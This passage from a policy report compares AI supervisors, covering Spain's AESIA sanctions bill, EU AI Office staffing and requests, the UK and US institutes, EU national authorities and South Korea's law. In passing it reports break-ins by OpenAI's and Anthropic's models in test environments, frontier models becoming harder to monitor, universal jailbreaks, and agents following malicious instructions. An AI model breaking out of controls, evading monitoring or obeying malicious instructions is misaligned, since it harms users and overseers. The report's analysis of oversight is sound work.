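| Prohibited practice | €35m or 7% of turnover | €35m or 7% |
| Most breaches of the rules for high-risk systems | €7.5m or 1% | €15m or 3% |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% |
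| Incomplete or inaccurate information | €500,000 or 0.5% | €7.5m or 1% |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. The lower ceiling for high-risk systems probably matters little, since companies care more about whether a regulator will catch them than about the size of the fine. The ceiling for incomplete answers is a bigger problem. A company that left a failed test out of its reply could argue that the reply was incomplete rather than misleading, and so halve its maximum fine. Any agency must first be able to get information that companies would rather keep, so parliament should restore the Act's ceiling for incomplete answers.

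Public bodies would pay no fines. If a ministry broke the rules, AESIA could declare the breach, issue a warning and order corrections. Many countries treat public bodies this way, because a fine would only move money within the state. But AESIA would supervise AI that the government uses to decide who gets benefits, and a published rebuke from an agency chaired by a secretary of state is unlikely to worry another ministry.

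The procedure is the best part of the bill. AESIA would have 18 months to decide a serious case and nine to decide a minor one, or the case would lapse, although AESIA could start again within the limitation period. The median Irish inquiry into a technology company took twice as long. AESIA could gather evidence in a preliminary investigation before the clock started. A company might stall until the deadline, but the general law on administrative procedure allows the deadline to be suspended in some circumstances, and AESIA should do so whenever a company answers late.

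AESIA would also be better placed to collect fines than Ireland's regulator, which has to wait for a court to confirm them. AESIA's decision would take effect once the short period for an administrative appeal had passed, and to delay payment the company would have to persuade a court to suspend it.

A company could also cut its fine by 25% by admitting responsibility and by another 25% by paying before the decision, provided it gave up its administrative appeal. If it later went to court, it would have to repay the discount. A company facing a €10 million fine could settle for €5 million, so it would have a strong reason not to fight if its case was weak. The public would receive only half the penalty, but years earlier.

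### The promise of independence

The government has conceded that AESIA's present statute is not good enough. Under the bill's second additional provision, the government would have six months from the law's entry into force to propose a reform of the agency. The reform would have to guarantee "full organic and functional independence", including a transparent appointment procedure, a fixed term, limited grounds for dismissal, sufficient resources, and freedom from instructions in inspections and sanctions. Giving AESIA's head the same protection as the AEPD's would remove most of the gap between the two agencies' scores.

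The provision requires the government only to begin the reform within six months and sets no date for finishing it. AESIA would be able to fine companies the day after the law appeared in the official gazette, while the ministry still controlled the council and could replace the director. An election or a change of minister could delay the reform for years.

The bill handles elections more carefully. AESIA would not supervise AI designed to influence voters until its independence reform took effect. The AI Act requires more independence from supervisors of such AI, so the drafters evidently accept that AESIA is not yet independent enough. They could have applied the same condition to AI that decides on public benefits, where a government also has an obvious interest in the outcome. Delaying AESIA's other powers would be a mistake, because the bill lets no other body fine companies for some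 of the practices the Act bans, such as social scoring.

### The case for AESIA

The government can fairly say that Spain started early and shared what it learned. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) calls the sandbox a satisfactory experience that put Spain ahead of the EU's own requirement. Officials from Poland and Lithuania visited AESIA in September 2026 for advice on applying the Act, as part of a European project described in Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). The visits suggest that other governments think they can learn from AESIA, though Spain was a partner in the project. They concerned how to apply the law and are not evidence that AESIA can win a dispute with a company.

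In its 2024 plan, AESIA defended its legal form on practical grounds, writing that a state agency can act more quickly and flexibly than other public bodies while keeping the usual financial controls. This was reasonable in 2023, when AESIA had to hire staff, run a sandbox and follow ongoing EU negotiations, all of which a ministry can help a new agency do. The arrangement becomes harder to defend once the agency starts deciding cases, and the government's promise of reform suggests that it agrees.

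Spain also has some political will to enforce. According to Euronews' *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA* (2026), on 21 September Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented a plan to regulate AI, criticised "tecno-oligarcas" and argued that self-regulation does not work. His support can help a supervisor that depends on the government, but it could disappear after the next election. A company that AESIA fined could also claim that the agency was carrying out the prime minister's campaign.

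Gago, the director, had been calmer the day before. In Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026), he denied that AI was running out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility. Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026) reported that he saw transparency as a way to build trust. His view is defensible for someone who deals mostly with recruitment tools and chatbots, and a supervisor who always sounded alarmed would lose credibility with companies. It is less reassuring about frontier models, which AESIA does not test. The difference in tone might mean that the director speaks freely, or it might reflect AESIA's duty to encourage the use of AI.

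The cabinet approved AESIA's statute by decree and could probably amend it the same way, without waiting for parliament. The amendment could give the director a five-year term, list the grounds for dismissal, bar the ministry from issuing guidelines on individual cases, and replace some of the ministry's council members with outside experts. A law would still be better, because a later cabinet could reverse these changes by another decree. But that cabinet would have to publish the reversal in the official gazette, whereas today a secretary of state can propose a new director without giving a reason.

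## The EU AI Office, the UK institute and other new supervisors assessed

Spain's AI agency cannot decide whether a frontier model stays on sale, because EU law reserves that decision for the European Commission and its AI Office. Outside the EU, the government bodies that know most about frontier models are in Britain and the United States, and they have no legal power to compel developers. South Korea has a binding law, but its fines are tiny. So far, no government has put strong powers and experienced testers in the same agency.

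### Who works at the AI Office

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before the Office gained its enforcement powers over them in August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure of over 40 in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 staff in the whole Office, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of those in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

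About three in ten of the EU AI Office's staff work on the safety of advanced models. The others include lawyers, administrators and policy staff. The European Commission says part of the Office's job is to promote "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI".

The Office has grown more slowly than planned. Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160, but Virkkunen's later figure was a little over 140. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may largely be the same posts as the roughly 40 contract jobs that the European Commission has advertised, which depend on the 2027 budget. If so, most of the new staff will arrive after the Office has started its first cases.

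An agency would need about forty people to review three major releases a year from five developers. The AI Office supervises far more companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

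The Office's current budget is harder to establish than its headcount. At the average staff costs the Commission uses for platform supervision, 140 people would cost between €19 million and €35 million a year, depending on how many are contract staff. Computing and outside experts would add to that.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the Office's approach was very cooperative until August, when it sent its first formal requests. These included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

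Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Those companies had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or had ignored earlier informal questions. If a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

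The Commission sent no security questions to some leading developers in August because it was already in close dialogue with them. This saves staff time, but Virkkunen did not name the companies. Informal conversations are also weaker evidence than formal replies, because a company can be fined for misleading the Commission in a formal reply.

The Office's requests about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the best evidence on whether it can get information a developer would rather keep private. Both companies volunteered some documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

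In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question matters most for future supervision because the weakness could affect every developer.

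Outsiders cannot see the replies, so they cannot yet tell whether the companies disclosed anything unfavourable. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. There is no public record of the Office testing a frontier model itself and publishing the result.

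### The planned investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc writes that they could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. If the cases open in January, about six months will have passed since the companies disclosed the break-ins. That is quick compared with a typical Irish inquiry into a technology company, which takes three years, but a developer may release several models in six months.

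The Act's exemption for research makes the legal ground uncertain. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around this by treating the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still be starting with a case it might lose, and a loss would show developers that the Office has little power over what happens inside their test environments. The Commission could reduce this risk by also examining the security of models that were already on the market at the time.

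The Commission, a political body, makes the decisions. The New York Times reported in September that President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical repercussions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises that report and a complaint by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament and ally of von der Leyen, that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

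The Commission has sounded tougher in public. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Such remarks put pressure on the companies, but they also let the companies' lawyers argue that the Commission had made up its mind before opening a case.

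The Commission is better placed than most national agencies to enforce a decision against a developer, because it can collect or secure its fines during an appeal and controls access to the whole EU market. It has not yet used either power against a company under the AI Act.

### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly the opposite profile. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many people as the AI Office's safety unit. Its annual budget was £66 million (about €76 million), compared with €48 million in the worked budget for a 150-person agency.

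The institute's cyber tests of OpenAI's Astra models are probably the best published work by any government body in this field. It also publishes findings that are unflattering to developers. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested.

The institute's weak point is its access to models. Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release in March 2025, although the company had made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. About sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking those commitments. The institute could neither demand earlier access nor delay the release, so how much it learns about a model depends largely on the developer's cooperation.

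Ministers can also redirect the institute at any time. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security, explicitly excluding bias and freedom of speech. The narrower focus is defensible because a body with a hundred specialists should not spread them too thinly. But the government did not have to consult Parliament, and a minister who found the institute's reports awkward could narrow its work again.

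### The argument over a British law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers by making it an arm's-length body. The government then repeatedly postponed the bill, and Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

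Supporters of a bill cite cases such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to argue that voluntary access fails when a company is in a hurry, as the companies most worth testing often are. They also argue that a law would protect the institute from ministers as well as from developers.

The best argument against a bill is that it could damage the institute's working relationships with developers. Developers' engineers speak more openly to visiting researchers than to investigators whose notes may end up in court. If the institute could fine companies, their lawyers would attend its calls. A law could give the institute only a right of access and leave fines to another regulator, but developers would expect the two bodies to share information, so some trust would still be lost.

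A legal right of access to models seems worth some loss of openness. Developers that now share models voluntarily would still have to share them, perhaps with less discussion, and developers that share nothing would have to start. The law's wording matters, though, because a right limited to released models would give the institute no more access than an ordinary customer has, apart from any internal versions the company chose to share.

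Another objection is that a British law might drive away developers or their investment, or annoy the US government. The concern about developers leaving is weak if the law applies to any model sold in Britain, because they could not avoid it by moving their offices. The concern about the US government is harder to dismiss, because it has threatened trade measures over European action against American technology companies.

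### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made it industry's main point of contact for testing, and tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By late 2026 it had a third name, CAISSI.

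The centre's published work shows testing skill. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. The result may well be right, but it suited a department that was promoting American AI abroad. The centre has not published anything as harsh about an American developer.

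Recent staff and budget figures are missing. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute, far less than its British counterpart spends. The centre can draw on the national laboratories and intelligence agencies, which have practical knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no British or European body has.

The centre has no more formal power than the UK institute, but American developers have strong reasons to cooperate with it because the same government buys their products and controls exports of the chips they depend on. However, the White House holds this influence, which delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6, and the centre cannot use it on its own.

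Democrats won both houses of Congress in the autumn elections and take control in January 2027, which makes a statute for the centre more likely. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The main proposals would leave the regulator in the Commerce Department, so a new law would probably strengthen the centre's powers more than its independence.

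### How many EU states have named their authorities

Under the AI Act, all 27 member states should have named their national authorities by 2 August 2025. The counts differ because the trackers measure different things:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcelin | March 2026 | Single contact points on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| Cullen International (2026) | April 2026 | National AI laws in force in 19 European countries | 3 |
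| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | States that have named both a market surveillance and a notifying authority | 9 of 27 |

The eight contact points slightly overstate progress, because the European Commission marks three of them, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. But the list also omits countries that have finished designating their authorities, such as Finland. The Future of Life Institute counted another 12 states with a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six with none of these: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

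Germany has since completed its designation, with a law that took effect on 29 July. At least ten states had done so a year after the deadline, and a few more probably will by December, since Poland's bill passed the lower house in June. The Commission can take late states to court, but the delay has done limited damage so far because the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

Denmark's status may depend on which rules are counted. The Future of Life Institute counts the country as complete because of a law in force since August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Both may be right if the 2025 law covers only the rules that applied at the time, such as the bans on certain practices, and not the transparency duties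 that began in August 2026.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies with AI Act duties in the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two-thirds of the countries divide supervision among existing regulators, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. These labels are debatable, since the map puts the Netherlands in the concentrated group although the Dutch draft law names ten sectoral authorities. The map also includes Austria and Belgium, which had not formally appointed anyone by June.

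Telecoms regulators are the most common choice. Cullen International found that nine of the 19 countries it surveyed had given them enforcement powers or proposed to.

### Germany, Italy and Ireland

Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. It is now the main market surveillance authority and the central office for complaints about AI, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The agency has about 3,000 staff and has fought energy and telecoms companies in court for decades, so it should be good at writing decisions that judges uphold. It is less clear how many of its staff can examine an AI system. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement by the association of German inspection companies, welcomed the choice and called for the rapid build-up of capable supervisors. Its members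 have an interest in this because they hope to assess AI products, but they would also notice if the agency could not understand their reports.

The Bundesnetzagentur's independence varies by subject. Ministers may not instruct it on energy networks, but the AI Act contains no equally explicit rule. The government's draft law therefore created a separate independent chamber inside the agency for AI in sensitive fields such as law enforcement and migration. A case about a recruitment tool would not have that protection, though officials used to deciding energy cases without the ministry may handle AI cases the same way.

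Italy made its National Cybersecurity Agency the AI supervisor and the government's digital agency the notifying authority. The cybersecurity agency knows how attackers use AI, as few other national supervisors do, but it seems to have less experience with problems such as algorithms that unfairly reject job applicants. The larger problem is that the prime minister appoints and can dismiss its director general. Parliament passed over Italy's data protection authority, which is independent of the government and had asked for the role. It was the only Italian regulator with a record of acting against a frontier developer, having forced OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023.

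Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, with the enterprise minister as contact point. A bill introduced in 2026 would create an AI Office of Ireland to coordinate them. FoxxeLabs' *Ireland Advances AI Office Creation as EU Ramps Up Implementation* describes the office as an independent statutory body under the enterprise department, due to be operational by 1 August 2026. The Commission's list still shows the minister as contact point, but it is so out of date that this is weak evidence of whether the office has opened.

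A coordinator that depends on 15 other bodies may struggle to get a decision from any of them. But Ireland matters less to AI supervision than to data protection, because the AI Act lets each country act on AI products in its own market without waiting for a lead authority. A slow Irish regulator therefore cannot hold up the others.

Hungary went furthest in the other direction and made the minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. No agency separates the minister from individual cases, so any decision to pursue or spare a company will raise questions about the reasons for it.

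### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates frontier developers directly. Companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the government. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, which gives officials someone to serve with an order. European regulators had no such representative when they fined Clearview AI.

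The supervisor is the Ministry of Science and ICT. It can demand documents, send officials into company premises and order a company to stop or correct a breach. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that in about half a minute. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

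The law has some force even though its fines are small. South Korea is one of ChatGPT's largest markets for paid subscriptions, and a public order from the ministry would embarrass OpenAI there. But the ministry would have to rely on that embarrassment, since a developer that thought the order mistaken could ignore it and pay only a small fine.

The ministry is also responsible for making South Korea a leading AI power, and its minister since 2025, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously ran the AI research arm of LG, one of the country's main developers. An AI safety institute inside a state research body does the technical testing. The institute opened in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff, and it can advise the ministry but cannot compel anyone.

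### The bodies compared

Resources come first because they limit what an agency can do on the other criteria. Cells have no figure where no reliable recent one is available.

| Body | Legal position | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the AI safety unit | No figure; staff alone perhaps €19–35m |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry, no statute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66m a year (2025) |
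| US centre (CAISSI) | Office in the Commerce Department, no statute | No figure | Up to $10m (2024) |
| Germany, Bundesnetzagentur | Federal agency with a statute | About 3,000 in all; no figure for AI | No figure for AI |
| Italy, cybersecurity agency | Agency under the prime minister | No figure for AI | No figure for AI |
| Ireland | 15 bodies, plus a planned statutory office | No figure | No figure |
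| Spain, AESIA | Agency under the digital ministry | 41 planned posts; number filled unknown | About €5m planned for 2024 |
| South Korea, science ministry | Ministry, with a separate testing institute | About 30 planned at the institute | No figure |

The next table sets the same bodies against the four tests. For the national authorities in the EU, the entries concern AI products only.

| Body | Gets information a developer would rather keep | Checks it with its own experts | Decides against the developer | Makes the decision hold |
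|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal power, in use since August; content of replies unknown | Small expert unit; no published test | No decision yet; politicians have the last word | Strong powers, untried |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only by agreement | Yes, the best public record | No power | No power |
| US centre | By agreement, with White House pressure behind it | Yes, on published evidence; capacity unknown | No power of its own | Only if the White House acts |
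| Germany | Legal power since July; no known use | Unknown | Unknown; good record in other sectors | Likely, given its experience in court |
| Italy | Legal power; no known use | Probably on security, unknown elsewhere | Doubtful if the government objects | Unknown |
| Ireland | Legal power, spread over 15 bodies | Unknown | Unknown | Doubtful, given the delays in collecting data protection fines |
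| Spain | Weak until its bill passes | Unknown | Doubtful while the ministry controls the council | Not until its bill passes |
| South Korea | Legal power, including entry to premises | Limited; small institute | Possible, but the ministry also promotes AI | Weak, because of the tiny fines |

The expertise column has the most "unknown" entries, and governments could fill them in with little effort. Their next Article 70 reports to the Commission on resources are due by 2 August 2027. A useful report would give the number of staff who have personally tested an AI system, because a total headcount also includes lawyers, administrators and, in Germany, railway inspectors.
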